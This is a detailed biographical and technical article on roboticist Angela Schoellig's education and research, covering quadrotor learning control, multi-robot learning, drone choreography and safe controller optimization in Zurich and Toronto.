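# Angela Schoellig: studies, research and posts in Zurich, Toronto and Munich

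## Her field and her studies in Stuttgart and Atlanta

Angela P. Schoellig is a German control engineer and roboticist. She works on robots that improve by learning from data, and on ways to keep them safe while they learn. Many of her experiments use quadrotors, which are small four-propeller aircraft, but she has also worked on self-driving cars. Her group at the Technical University of Munich describes her goal in its biography of her as letting robots learn "from past experiments and from each other."

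| Years | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2008 | University of Stuttgart | Student |
| 2006–2007 | Georgia Institute of Technology, Atlanta | Master's student |
| 2008–2012 | ETH Zurich | Doctoral researcher |
| 2013–2022 | University of Toronto | Assistant, later associate professor |
| Since 2022 | Technical University of Munich | Humboldt Professor |

### A quadrotor in the wind

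Control engineers try to make a machine do what they want in spite of whatever disturbs it. Suppose a quadrotor has to fly along a straight line while wind blows from the side. An engineer would normally begin with a dynamics model, a set of equations that predict how the robot will move in response to a command. For the sideways motion alone, a very simple model is

m · a = u + w

where m is the mass of the quadrotor, a its sideways acceleration, u the sideways force it produces by tilting, and w the force of the wind.

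Feedback control measures an error as it occurs and corrects for it. Suppose a quadrotor is a distance e from its line and moving sideways at speed v. A basic feedback rule applies the force u = −k·e − d·v, which pushes the quadrotor back towards the line in proportion to the distance and brakes it in proportion to the speed. In a steady wind of force w, the quadrotor stops drifting where the push balances the wind, at e = w/k. If w is 0.5 newtons and k is 5 newtons per metre, the quadrotor flies 10 centimetres off its line for as long as the wind lasts. Engineers can remove a steady offset by adding a term that accumulates past error, but the accumulation takes time, and the next gust pushes the quadrotor off its line again.

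A feedforward signal is a command planned in advance. If the engineer knows about the wind beforehand, the controller can add −0.5 newtons from the start, and the quadrotor stays on the line. An imperfect estimate still helps, since with a planned correction of −0.4 newtons, the same feedback rule leaves an error of only 2 centimetres.

In her doctoral thesis, *Improving Tracking Performance by Learning from Past Data*, Schoellig (2012) attributed the limits of ordinary feedback control to a dynamics model that is never fully accurate and a controller that compensates for a disturbance only once it is happening. A robot can use past data to learn to "react" better, by changing the feedback rule, or to learn how to "act" in the first place, by changing the feedforward signal.

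With k at 50, the offset in the example shrinks to 1 centimetre, but a very large k can make the flight unstable because measurements and motors take time. If the correction arrives late, the quadrotor may already be crossing the line, and the push then drives it further out on the other side. The swings can grow until it crashes. Engineers call a motion asymptotically stable if a small enough disturbance leaves the system close to where it should be and the remaining deviation dies away. Formally, for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the desired motion stays within ε of it, and for small enough starting errors the deviation tends to zero over time.

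A constraint is a limit that the robot must not violate, such as a minimum distance from a wall or a maximum thrust. The quadrotor in Schoellig's thesis weighed 468 grams, and its four rotors could produce about 2.4 times the force needed to hold it up. A quadrotor resists a side wind by tilting, and the more it tilts, the less of its thrust points upwards. In a strong enough wind, whatever the feedback rule, no tilt will keep the quadrotor both at its height and on its line.

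### Why trial and error is harder for a robot

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the wind example, the reward at each moment could be higher the closer the quadrotor is to its line. A program tries out commands, records the reward that follows, and gradually shifts towards the commands that brought more reward. Its simplest forms need no dynamics model, which is useful when the wind is hard to model. However, the program often finds out that a command is bad by sending it to the motors.

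In a 2017 article from U of T Engineering, the University of Toronto's engineering faculty, Schoellig compared training robots with training computers to recognise faces. She said it is "not a big deal" if a computer fails to recognise a face, but a robot that makes a mistake could crash. She added that engineers can train a computer on millions of photos, but that collecting as much data with a robot is expensive and difficult.

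The first half of this holds for training, where a wrong label breaks nothing and doesn't change the next photograph, but a mistaken face match can do a great deal of harm once the police act on it. A wrong command to a quadrotor changes its position, its speed and what it can still do a moment later, so one error can lead to another. Flying conditions also change. In the same article, U of T Engineering described a project on delivery drones for remote communities in northern Canada, where the drones would have to adapt to shifting wind and light.

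Letting a robot crash in simulation instead helps a good deal, but a simulator is itself a dynamics model, and its errors matter most in the situations that engineers understand least. According to Schoellig's thesis, aerodynamics, battery behaviour and motor dynamics all significantly affect a quadrotor at high speed and are difficult to model. Some learning on the real machine is therefore hard to avoid. Schoellig told the Toronto faculty that the difficulty is designing algorithms flexible enough to let a robot experiment but rigid enough to keep it safe as it does.

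### Engineering cybernetics at Stuttgart

In 2002, Schoellig enrolled at the University of Stuttgart to study engineering cybernetics (*Technische Kybernetik*). That year she also did an internship at the equipment maker Dürr on the use of robots for painting car and aircraft bodies. The name "cybernetics" goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose 1948 book *Cybernetics* treated control and communication in animals and machines as a single subject. The engineering degree keeps much of that breadth. Students learn to describe mathematically how a system changes over time, predict its behavior and design a controller for it, using much the same mathematics whether the system is a vehicle, a chemical reactor or a living cell.

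In 2005 she received the Professor Peter Sagirow Award, which went to the top two of 70 students in the undergraduate programme. She was at Stuttgart from 2002 to 2008, with the year in Atlanta in the middle, according to the curriculum vitae in her doctoral thesis. The date of the award supports this order, though some profiles wrongly say that she started out in the United States and returned to Germany for a second master's degree.

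The confusion probably comes from the name of the degree. The title page of her doctoral thesis lists her as a *Diplom-Ingenieurin*. The Diplom was a single long German degree with no separate bachelor's stage, and her curriculum vitae describes it as equivalent to an M.Sc. English-language biographies, including the Technical University of Munich's *Prof. Dr. Angela P. Schoellig*, give only "M.Sc." and the year 2008. Because her M.Sc. from Georgia Tech is dated 2007, the German degree looks like a second one that she began afterwards.

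### Vehicles with old information

At Stuttgart she worked with Frank Allgöwer, head of the university's institute for systems theory and control. Her student research project there, which she completed in July 2006 under Ulrich Münz's supervision, was about stability. *Stabilitätsanalyse von vernetzten Systemen mit Verzögerungen in der Datenübertragung* (Schöllig, 2006; her early papers keep the German spelling of her name) begins with the driverless vehicles that carry containers around the port of Hamburg. The vehicles send one another their positions and speeds, and each message arrives a little late. If the delay is long, a vehicle may register a stretch of road as free when another vehicle is already on it.

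Her model of such a network is compact:

dx/dt = a·x(t) + b·C·x(t − τ)

Here x lists the states of all network members. The number a describes how each member responds to its own current state, b is the strength of the influence between members, the matrix C shows which members are connected, and τ is the delay. The task is to find the delays for which the whole network is stable.

Two members are enough to see how this works. Let a = −1, so that each would settle down if left alone, and let them influence each other with equal strength and opposite signs. If b is smaller in size than a, the network is stable however late the messages come. If the coupling is stronger, there is a limit. Instability begins when the network can sustain an oscillation, which for this pair happens at the frequency ω = √(b² − a²), and the shortest delay that permits it is

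τ = arctan(|a|/ω) / ω

For b = −1.5, the limit is about 0.653 units of time. Schöllig simulated a two-member network with delays just below and just above it, at 0.65 and 0.66.

Most of the project compares ways of finding such limits in larger networks, with members connected in a star, a ring or a full mesh. Frequency-domain methods test for the oscillation directly, as above. Time-domain methods can prove stability by identifying a quantity, rather like energy, that must keep falling as the system moves. Failing to find one usually does not prove instability, so these tests can reject harmless delays. She also examined delays that vary over time, which are closer to those in real communication networks.

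She was first author on a conference paper from the same line of work, *Topology-Dependent Stability of a Network of Dynamical Systems with Communication Delays* (Schöllig, Münz and Allgöwer, 2007).

### Atlanta: when the rules change on the way

Schoellig went to Atlanta in 2006 on an exchange programme between Stuttgart and Georgia Tech, with scholarships from the German Academic Exchange Service and the Cusanuswerk, a Catholic foundation for gifted students. She earned her master's degree in engineering science and mechanics through the school of civil engineering. Her adviser, Magnus Egerstedt, was a control theorist in electrical engineering.

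Egerstedt also brought her together with Peter Caines of McGill University in Montreal, and the group soon published its first results. *A Hybrid Bellman Equation for Bimodal Systems* (Caines, Egerstedt and colleagues, 2007), with her as fourth author, was presented at a conference in Pisa in April. She was first author of the sequel, which the group presented in New Orleans that December.

These papers and her master's thesis, *Optimal Control of Hybrid Systems with Regional Dynamics* (Schöllig, 2007), are about systems whose dynamics model depends on where the system is. An everyday example would be a quadrotor flying out from behind a building into open wind, though the thesis itself is more abstract. One set of equations applies in the sheltered region and another outside it, with the switch at the boundary. Engineers call such systems hybrid because they combine continuous motion with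 discrete jumps between sets of equations.

The task is to get from a given start to a given end in a fixed time while minimizing some quantity, such as control effort. This is hard because the best path depends on both which regions to pass through and how to move within each. In *A Hybrid Bellman Equation for Systems with Regional Dynamics*, Schöllig, Caines and colleagues (2007) separated these decisions into three levels. The top level uses a map of which regions touch to find every possible sequence of regions. The middle level uses an equation to find the best points and times for crossing the boundaries. The bottom level uses standard methods to fill in the path between crossings.

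The equation in the middle does most of the work. It rests on the principle of optimality, a standard idea from the mathematician Richard Bellman: if a whole route is the best one, then the rest of it, from any point along the way, must also be the best way to finish. Write c for the lowest cost of moving between two points within one region, and V_K for the lowest cost of a journey with exactly K switches. Leaving out some of the notation,

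V_K(start, end, T) = minimum of [ c(start, p, t) + V_(K−1)(p, end, T − t) ]

where the minimum runs over every boundary point p, every crossing time t and every region that the system could enter next. With no switches left, V_0 is simply c. A computer can therefore begin with journeys that never switch, use those costs to find the best journeys with one switch, and carry on up to whatever maximum the user has set. The cheapest result overall is the answer.

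A route with more switches can be better than a direct one. In her slides for a talk at ETH Zurich on 30 January 2008, *Optimal Control of Hybrid Systems with Regional Dynamics*, Schöllig (2008) gave an example with two regions in which the cost was about 3.865 with one switch, 3.866 with two and 3.867 with three, so the direct route was only slightly better. In another system three switches were best, even though the program could use up to 20.

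The method's advantages are that the costs within each region can be computed beforehand and that the computer needs a grid of points only along the boundaries and in time, rather than throughout the space. Because the grid gives an approximation, the guarantee of a best route is exact only in theory, and it covers only routes up to the chosen number of switches. More important for her later work, the method takes the equations in every region as given and does not correct a model that turns out to be wrong.

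Robots appear in a late chapter of the Schöllig thesis, on steering a whole group through a leader. That fits her account of how she came to the field. She told U of T Engineering that during her master's studies she worked with mathematical models that could describe anything from chemical reactions in a living cell to the movements of birds, and that she was hooked when she learned that such mathematics could also be used to program robots. She wanted work "where you directly see the impact and the result." Researchers describe flocks with the same kind of network equations that she used for vehicles and groups of robots, though neither the Stuttgart project nor the Atlanta thesis is about cells or birds.

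In 2007 she also interned at the space company EADS Astrium in Friedrichshafen, in a group that planned future science missions. She completed the Stuttgart Diplom in 2008 and began her doctorate at ETH Zurich the same year.

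## Doctoral research at ETH Zurich: flying robots that improve with practice

In Zurich, Schoellig studied what a robot can do when its equations of motion are wrong, whereas the method she had developed in Atlanta took them as given. From 2008 to 2012 she was a doctoral researcher at ETH Zurich's Institute for Dynamic Systems and Control under Raffaello D'Andrea, a control engineer who had co-founded the warehouse-robot company Kiva Systems. At her doctoral examination, she pointed out that automated systems typically make the same mistakes every time they repeat a task. She wanted robots to practise, much as musicians practise hard passages before they go on stage.

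### The Flying Machine Arena

Her experiments took place in the Flying Machine Arena, an indoor flight space measuring 10 metres in each direction. It has nets on three sides, a glass front for visitors on the fourth, and 12-centimetre-thick foam mattresses on the floor. Eight motion-capture cameras follow reflective markers on each quadrotor and measure its position to about a millimetre, 200 times a second. Ordinary computers calculate the commands and send them by radio. On average, about 35 milliseconds pass between sending a command and detecting its effect. A quadrotor moving at 2 metres per second covers 7 centimetres in that time, so feedback always relies on slightly outdated information.

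The arena suited learning by trial and error. Its quadrotors, a commercial model with new electronics, were 53 centimetres across and usually survived even a hard crash with little damage. The group could also run the same control software in simulation first. However, the arena was sheltered from the weather, and few robots outdoors can measure their position to a millimetre.

Schoellig credited Sergei Lupashin, Markus Hehn, Michael Sherback and Guillaume Ducard with major contributions to the arena, and Felix Althaus, Christoph Wegmüller, Lorenz Meier, Thomas Kägi and Flavio Fontana with further features. She worked closely with Lupashin and shared an office with another control researcher, Sebastian Trimpe.

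### Learning one flight by repeating it

Iterative learning control improves a single repeated motion by adjusting the feedforward signal after each trial. The field grew rapidly after a 1984 paper by Suguru Arimoto and colleagues, and engineers had used it mostly on stationary machines such as industrial robots and chemical reactors. Oliver Purwin and D'Andrea had already applied it to quadrotors flying horizontally from one point to another. Schoellig wanted to handle more general paths and account for the motors' limits. She and D'Andrea published the core algorithm in 2009, testing it on the task of swinging up a pendulum. Fabian Mueller, a student she supervised, then worked with them on the quadrotor version.

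The algorithm needs a dynamics model, a planned path, and the commands that would produce this path if the model were exact. From then on it deals only in deviations from the plan. Write u for the list of all changes to the commands during one flight, and x for the list of all resulting deviations in position, speed and tilt. For trial number j,

x_j = F·u_j + d_j + noise

The matrix F comes from the dynamics model and describes how a change to any one command affects every later moment of the flight. The list d_j is the recurring disturbance, which is everything that pushes the quadrotor off its path in much the same way each time, including errors in the model. One test flight lasted 2.26 seconds, with new commands every 0.02 seconds, which makes 113 time steps. Each step has two commands and five measured quantities, so u has 226 entries and d has 565.

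The quadrotor first flies the path with its existing commands. The program learns only after the flight, so the 35-millisecond delay does little harm here. If an error appeared one second into the flight, the program can change a command that came before it.

The second step is to estimate the recurring disturbance. For this Schoellig used a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement according to how reliable each one is. If y_j is the list of measured deviations and d̂ the estimate of d, the rule is

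d̂_j = d̂_(j−1) + K_j·(y_j − F·u_j − d̂_(j−1))

The bracket contains the part of the measured deviation that the old estimate did not predict. The gain K_j determines how much of this part goes into the new estimate. A high gain speeds up learning, but a random gust in one flight can then distort the commands for the next.

The third step is to choose new commands that should cancel the estimated disturbance. Leaving out some weights, the program looks for the u_(j+1) that minimizes

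‖F·u_(j+1) + d̂_j‖ + α·‖D·u_(j+1)‖

subject to L·u_(j+1) ≤ q_max

The first term is the predicted deviation in the next flight. The second penalizes jerky commands, with α setting how strongly. Without this penalty, the commands jittered back and forth within the allowed limits, even in simulations with no noise. The last line contains the constraints, such as the maximum thrust of each rotor and the maximum turn rate. The optimization problem is convex, so any solution that is the best in its neighbourhood is the best overall, and standard software finds it quickly. A desktop computer took 0.17 seconds to solve the problem for the 2.26-second flight.

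Learning also needs some spare thrust. If the planned path already used all the thrust the motors could produce, no correction could add more. Schoellig therefore planned the paths as if each rotor could produce at most 4.5 newtons per kilogram of the quadrotor's mass, and let the learning step use up to 5.5.

In an invented example with a single number, the target is 1.0 and the result always comes out 0.2 below the command. The program initially has no information about this offset. The gain is one half, so the program corrects half of its estimation error after each trial.

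| Trial | Command | Result | Disturbance estimate after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.95 | −0.175 |

The remaining error halves with each trial. With a gain of one, the second trial would hit the target, but only because this example has no noise.

### Stopping a bad trial early

The matrix F is a good approximation only near the planned path. If the quadrotor strays too far, the program interprets the measurements incorrectly and may correct in the wrong direction. Because large deviations can also be dangerous, Schoellig added an optional rule that ends a trial as soon as the deviation passes a set bound. The program then learns only from the part of the flight before the stop, and uses the original commands for the rest of the next attempt. As the first part improves, the quadrotor gets further along the path.

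In one experiment the bound was 10 centimetres of height error, and the quadrotor first completed the whole path on its fifth attempt. In another, the bound was 20 centimetres in any direction within the plane of flight. The third attempt ended sooner than the second, but the fifth again reached the end of the path. The bound has to be larger than the random variation between flights, or the quadrotor may never finish. Most of the experiments did not use the rule and still converged.

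This makes practice safer but does not guarantee safety, because the program detects the deviation only after it has happened, and the constraints in the optimization apply to the predicted flight, which can differ from the real one.

### What the quadrotors achieved

In the first set of experiments, the quadrotor flew a diagonal line and an S-shape in a vertical plane. The learned commands set its thrust and roll rate directly, and no camera feedback corrected its path during flight. The first attempt at the diagonal was far off. After five or six trials, the error on both paths was about as large as the random variation between flights with identical commands.

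That variation was considerable because a small error in the starting angle affects the rest of the trial. The program therefore waited before each trial until the quadrotor's speed was below 1 centimetre per second along each axis.

Mueller, Schoellig and D'Andrea, in *Iterative Learning of Feed-Forward Corrections for High-Performance Tracking*, combined the learning with feedback from the cameras. An ordinary feedback controller dealt with random disturbances during the flight, while the learning algorithm changed the desired positions that this controller received. They also no longer derived F by hand. They ran a simulation repeatedly, nudged one entry of the command list up and then down, and recorded the effect:

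column i of F = (y_up − y_down) / (2·Δu)

Here Δu is the size of the nudge. The method works for any system that engineers can simulate, including one that already has a feedback controller.

The new test path was an S-shape 2 metres long, which the quadrotor flew in about 2.5 seconds. After five to six trials the average position error was 2 to 3 centimetres, about the same as when the quadrotor hovered. The learned signal commanded earlier and larger left and right movements than the planned path, to make up for the delay and for the controller's tendency to cut corners. The team repeated the learning process ten times with similar results. Across different paths, learning typically took fewer than ten trials.

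The feedback controller alone did much worse, but the comparison somewhat favours learning, because the team deliberately chose an aggressive path to show the limits of feedback and used its own standard controller as the baseline. A better controller would have left less to learn. Still, the learning algorithm made the quadrotor about as accurate in fast flight as it was when hovering, and the same equipment could probably not have done much better.

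The group turned the method into a slalom demonstration. In *Slalom Racing and Flight Dances*, Schoellig (2013) described how the computer first planned a path around the poles and then looked for the speeds that would get the quadrotor through in the shortest time within its limits. The quadrotor practised above the poles and came down to fly the course only once it was accurate enough to pass between them.

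### Where the method stops working

The algorithm can correct only disturbances that recur, so random ones are its most basic limit. In the side-wind example, the quadrotor would learn to push against a steady wind force of 0.5 newtons and remove the 10-centimetre offset. If the wind then blew equally hard from the other side, the learned push would add to it, and the offset would grow to 20 centimetres until further trials corrected it.

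The method also needs a path that the robot can fly and a model that is at least roughly right. The experiments suggest that a rough model is enough for following the path, since the quadrotor recovered from large initial errors. An inaccurate model of the constraints is more of a problem, because it can allow commands that the motors cannot carry out or exclude usable ones.

The quadrotor's learning also applies to only one path, so it has to start again from zero on a new path, even a similar one. Schoellig listed transferring knowledge between tasks as a direction for future research. The limitation matters less for jobs that repeat the same route, such as inspecting a bridge or filming a scene, though outdoor wind would still vary from flight to flight.

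### Do robots learn faster in a group?

The arena had a fleet of nearly identical quadrotors, so an obvious idea was to let them pool their experience. Schoellig studied this with D'Andrea and Javier Alonso-Mora, a student who co-authored the work. They asked whether robots practising the same task at the same time would each learn it better with access to the others' measurements.

In their model, each robot's recurring disturbance has a part that all the robots share and a part of its own. Let s be the variance of the shared part and r the variance of the individual part, where variance is a measure of how widely a quantity spreads. The random noise has variance 1. If N robots have each flown j times and pooled all their data, the uncertainty that remains about one robot's disturbance is

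p = (s + r + j·r² + j·N·s·r) / ((1 + j·r)·(1 + j·r + j·N·s))

If the robots are identical, r is zero and the formula shrinks to

p = s / (1 + j·N·s)

Only the product of j and N matters now, so ten robots flying once learn as much as one robot flying ten times. This learning translates fully into better flying if the only noise is measurement error, for example from the cameras. With s = 1 and ten flights each, pooling data among ten robots cuts the uncertainty from about 0.091 to 0.010.

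Small differences between robots quickly reduce the benefit of sharing data. If the individual part is as large as the shared part, so that s and r are both 1, sharing takes the same ten robots only from about 0.095 to 0.092, which hardly justifies the radio traffic. After ten flights, each robot has enough data of its own that data from the others adds little.

The other obstacle is process noise, meaning random disturbances to the flight itself. Even a robot that knows its recurring disturbance perfectly will be pushed off course by the next gust. When all the noise is process noise, pooling can reduce the expected squared error after j flights by a factor of at most (1 + j)/j, however many robots take part. This limit is 2 after the first flight and only 1.1 after the tenth.

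Pooling can even do harm if the program overestimates how similar the robots are. Schoellig and D'Andrea examined the effect of such errors in a follow-up paper. Suppose that ten robots share only half of their disturbance variance, which totals 0.1, but the program treats them as identical. Each robot's estimate then moves towards the group's average instead of its own value. Its uncertainty never falls below 0.045, whereas that of a robot learning alone would get ever closer to zero. Underestimating the similarity loses some of the benefit, but under the model's assumptions it never makes pooling worse than learning alone.

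This was a rather discouraging result for someone whose stated goal includes robots that learn from each other. But it is narrow, and has little bearing on robots that divide up a task or on a new robot that could start from an experienced one's data instead of from nothing. Schoellig returned to transfer between robots in Toronto.

### Dancing to a beat

The other half of her doctorate was about flying to music. It began as a project with Federico Augugliaro, then a bachelor's student. In the first experiments, a quadrotor swung from side to side and had to reach the end of each swing exactly on the beat. People hear two notes as simultaneous if they are less than about 30 milliseconds apart, so even a small delay would spoil the effect.

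The desired motion is a wave, A·cos(ωt), where A is the width of the swing to either side and ω sets its tempo. Under feedback control the quadrotor flew a wave of the same tempo, but with the wrong width and slightly out of time:

g·A·cos(ωt + φ)

The factor g is the amplitude error and φ is the phase error, or shift in time. Once both are known, the program corrects for them by commanding (A/g)·cos(ωt − φ) instead. If a quadrotor swings 25 per cent too wide and arrives a tenth of a second late, the program commands 80 per cent of the width and starts a tenth of a second early.

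To measure φ, the program multiplies the quadrotor's position by a cosine and a sine of the same tempo and averages each product over a full swing. The ratio of the two averages gives the shift. The program can do this during the performance, but it needs at least one full swing to get a reliable value, and the audience would see the mistake in the meantime. Schoellig and another student, Clemens Wiltsche, therefore measured the corrections in test flights beforehand. They found that g and φ depended on the tempo and direction of the motion but hardly at all on its width. One test flight at each tempo was enough for a large family of three-dimensional movements.

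Some choreography is physically impossible for a quadrotor to fly, whatever corrections are made. Schoellig worked with Hehn, Lupashin and D'Andrea to develop a check that finds such moves before anyone tries to fly them. For example, swinging a metre to either side at 120 beats per minute takes a peak sideways acceleration of about four times gravity, but the thesis quadrotor could produce a total thrust of only a little over twice its weight.

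The group's performances included a duet to music from *Pirates of the Caribbean* and a later piece for five quadrotors. People still matched most of the movements to the music by hand. Schoellig hoped for a system that could choreograph any song automatically, and she returned to the idea years later with the drone choreography system SwarmGPT. The flights were also good publicity, and by the time of the thesis, the arena's videos had more than 4.5 million views on YouTube.

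### Examination and prizes

Schoellig's doctoral examination took place on 30 July 2012, with D'Andrea as examiner and the American control engineer Andrew Alleyne as co-examiner. A live demonstration in the arena followed the talk. The thesis is dated 2012, but some listings give 2013 as the year of the doctorate, which is probably when the degree was formally completed. Her examination slides list the paper with Mueller as "to appear", while the thesis includes its publication details, so she must have finished the final version after the examination.

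The thesis won her the ETH Medal, which the university awards for outstanding theses. She also received the 2013 prize of the Dimitris N. Chorafas Foundation, which rewards exceptional doctoral research at the foundation's partner universities.

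## Toronto, 2013 to 2022: the Dynamic Systems Lab and safe robot learning

In 2013 Schoellig joined the University of Toronto's Institute for Aerospace Studies as an assistant professor and set up her research group, the Dynamic Systems Lab. She became an associate professor in the summer of 2020, according to the Humboldt Foundation's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*.

In Zurich her quadrotors had learned to fly one path at a time in a sheltered hall. The new lab wanted robots that could work for long periods in changing environments. The group explained in the University of Toronto Institute for Aerospace Studies' *Dynamic Systems* that existing robots rely on engineers knowing the environment and the task in advance. Its own approach combined such prior knowledge with data that the robot collected as it worked.

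### From the flight hall to the hills

An early example was a project with Timothy Barfoot, a roboticist at the same institute, and Chris Ostafew. Their 2014 paper, which appears in the Dynamic Systems Lab's *Foundations of Robot Learning, Control, and Planning*, is about wheeled robots that find their way outdoors by camera, without GPS. The robots still drove the same route repeatedly, but they stored what they learned in a different form. In outline, their dynamics model was

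next state = f(state, command) + g(state, command, other conditions)

Here f is a simple textbook model of a vehicle and g is the error in that model. The Zurich work used a list of disturbances for one path. Ostafew, Schoellig and Barfoot instead used a function, and estimated it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and gives the uncertainty at each point. If a robot has learned how much it slides in a bend at two speeds, the Gaussian process can also predict the slide at a speed in between.

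The controller used these predictions for model predictive control: it planned a short sequence of commands, carried out only the first, and then planned again from where the robot ended up. The experiments covered more than 1.8 kilometres, with a 50-kilogram robot on steep, uneven hills and a 160-kilogram one at speeds of up to 1 metre per second. Both robots started with a generic vehicle model and learned to reduce their own errors.

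The planning takes a lot of computation because the computer has to evaluate the learned function many times before each command. In 2021 Schoellig and Christopher McKinnon published a way to move part of that function out of the planning step. They described the remaining error with a set of coefficients that the robot could update quickly when conditions changed.

### Can one robot use another's experience?

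Schoellig's doctoral work had suggested that pooling data helps little if the robots differ even slightly. One way around this is to make different robots behave alike. In 2022, SiQi Zhou, Karime Pereida, Wenda Zhao and Schoellig published a method that uses a neural network to make a robot respond to commands as a chosen reference model would. The network's design limits how sharply its output can change with its input, which allowed the team to guarantee stability. If a light and a heavy quadrotor both followed the same reference model, a feedforward signal learned on one should largely work on the other.

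Their experiments tested only the first half of that idea. An off-the-shelf quadrotor balanced an upright pendulum while hovering or flying in circles, but the experiments did not transfer its experience to a second machine.

The lab also wanted teams of robots to improve over time without a central computer, as it explained in *Multiagent Coordination and Learning*. Each robot would rely on its own observations and its nearest neighbours. Some of its work on teams dealt with coordination without learning. In 2020, for instance, Carlos Luis, Marijan Vukosavljev and Schoellig published a planning method they had tested on up to 20 drones flying close together.

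### Tuning a quadrotor without crashing it

Even a simple feedback controller has parameters to set, such as how hard it pushes the quadrotor back towards its line. Engineers usually start from a dynamics model and then adjust them by hand on the real machine. A program could adjust them instead, but the most informative settings to try are often far from the current one, and some of them cause a crash.

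In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) found a safer way to optimize quadrotor controllers. They adapted SafeOpt, an algorithm that Krause had helped to develop. Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause were computer scientists at ETH Zurich. The paper came out at a robotics conference in 2016.

The method needs no model of the quadrotor. After each test flight the program calculates a performance score, and a Gaussian process predicts the scores of settings that it has not yet tried. With a single noise-free flight the calculation is short. Suppose that the scores are initially uncertain by an amount s around zero, and that the flight scores y. For another setting, whose score has correlation ρ with the first,

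predicted score μ = ρ·y

uncertainty σ = s·√(1 − ρ²)

Close to the tested setting, ρ is almost 1, so the prediction is close to y and the uncertainty is small. Far away, ρ approaches zero and the flight provides almost no information. With more flights and noisy scores, the program does the same calculation with matrices.

It may then try a setting only if

μ − β·σ ≥ J_min

where J_min is the lowest acceptable score and β sets the degree of caution. Take a threshold of 0, a β of 2 and a predicted score of 2. If the uncertainty is 0.5, the left side is 2 − 1 = 1 and the program may try the setting. If the uncertainty is 1.2, the left side is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 and it may not, although it expects the same score in both cases.

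The safe region therefore grows outwards from settings the quadrotor has already flown. If s is 1 and the first flight scores 2, the rule permits only settings with a correlation above about 0.71. With the correlation formula Berkenkamp and his colleagues used, this limits a change in one of the quadrotor's two settings to about 0.03.

The program considers two kinds of candidate among the permitted settings. Some could still be the best, because their optimistic score, μ + β·σ, is at least as high as the best cautious score found so far. Others could enlarge the safe region, because a good result there would give enough confidence to permit settings that are currently ruled out. The program tests the candidate whose score is most uncertain.

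The experiment used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a commercial quadrotor whose built-in controller was a trade secret, so the team could not model it accurately. In each test the quadrotor had to move 1 metre along a horizontal line and was scored on 5 seconds of flight. The two settings determined how strongly the quadrotor reacted to its distance from the target and to its speed. The program could choose from 10,000 combinations, including some that were certain to cause a crash.

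The method began with a stable but poor controller and first tried settings very close to it. It then took larger steps to expand the safe region, and finally searched more finely around the best results. None of the settings it tried in 30 evaluations performed below the threshold, and the best controller moved the quadrotor quickly and smoothly to its target. A standard Bayesian optimization program, which has no such safety rule, would have started with an unstable combination. This comparison slightly favors the new method because, as the three acknowledged, an engineer would have excluded the obviously dangerous settings first.

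### How much the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds only with high probability and under several assumptions. The search must start from a setting that is already safe, and the score must change about as smoothly as the Gaussian process assumes. If the score drops sharply between two neighbouring settings, the program may approve an unsafe one, and the mistake would show up only in flight. Engineers can reduce this risk by assuming a rougher function, but the search then takes more flights.

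The multiple of 2 is less cautious than it may look. Even if the statistical model is exactly right, a setting that only just passes the rule has about a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold. Thirty independent tests of such borderline settings would produce at least one failure about half the time. The risk in the experiment was probably much lower, because many of the tests were not borderline and their scores were correlated.

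The method also defines safety only as a good enough score. Unstable flights usually score badly over a long enough period, but a quadrotor could score well and still pass too close to a wall. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2023) extended the method to handle safety constraints separate from the score. Changing weather is another difficulty, since a setting that was safe in still air may not be safe in wind.

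The search also becomes harder with more settings. The experiment had 100 possible values for each of two settings, and six settings at the same resolution would give a trillion combinations. Still, the result was valuable because the program improved a real machine that nobody had modelled, and did so in 30 short flights.

### Three levels of safety

By 2021 researchers had claimed some form of safe learning in hundreds of papers, but they often meant different things by it. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021), a review by Schoellig and six members of her lab, proposed a common scale. It expresses each constraint as a quantity c that should not rise above zero. For a quadrotor that must stay at least half a metre from a wall, c would be 0.5 minus its distance from the wall in metres.

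| Level | Requirement | Meaning for the quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| III | c ≤ 0 at all times | It never comes too close |
| II | c ≤ 0 with at least probability p | It is unlikely to be too close at any given moment |
| I | The method discourages c > 0 | It may come too close, but at a penalty |

Level II can be weaker than it sounds, because the probability applies to each time step. With p at 99 per cent and 50 steps per second, a ten-second flight could break the constraint five times on average.

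The review sorted methods into three groups. Those in the first group start with a dynamics model and learn its errors, as the outdoor robots did, and they usually reach Level II or III. In one simulation, Brunke and colleagues gave two controllers a quadrotor model with 150 per cent of the true mass. An ordinary predictive controller soon crossed a position limit. The other used a Gaussian process, trained on 80 seconds of data, to correct the model, and kept a margin that depended on how uncertain the correction was.

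The second group consists of reinforcement learning methods that encourage safe behaviour, for example by penalizing dangerous actions. They need less prior knowledge but generally reach only Level I. Methods in the third group add a check to a controller that has no safety guarantee of its own. The check is often a safety filter, which changes a proposed command as little as possible to keep the robot within its constraints.

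Brunke and colleagues pointed out that all of these guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check before the robot starts work. Most methods also assume that the robot can measure its own position and speed directly. That was nearly true in the Flying Machine Arena, but a robot outdoors may have to estimate them from camera images, and errors in that estimate can undermine the guarantee. Many methods also needed a lot of computation and had only worked on small problems. The review left open how groups of robots could learn safely from data. It listed another challenge in robots whose equations change abruptly, such as walking robots when a foot touches the ground. These are hybrid systems, which Schoellig had studied in her master's thesis.

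### A common test for rival methods

Researchers tested their methods on different problems and seldom published their code, which made it hard to tell which methods worked best. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) offered a free set of simulations for comparing them. It includes a cart that must balance a pole, a quadrotor that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. The tasks are to hold a steady position or follow a path. Users can add constraints, vary the mass or starting position, and disturb the measurements, the commands or the robot itself.

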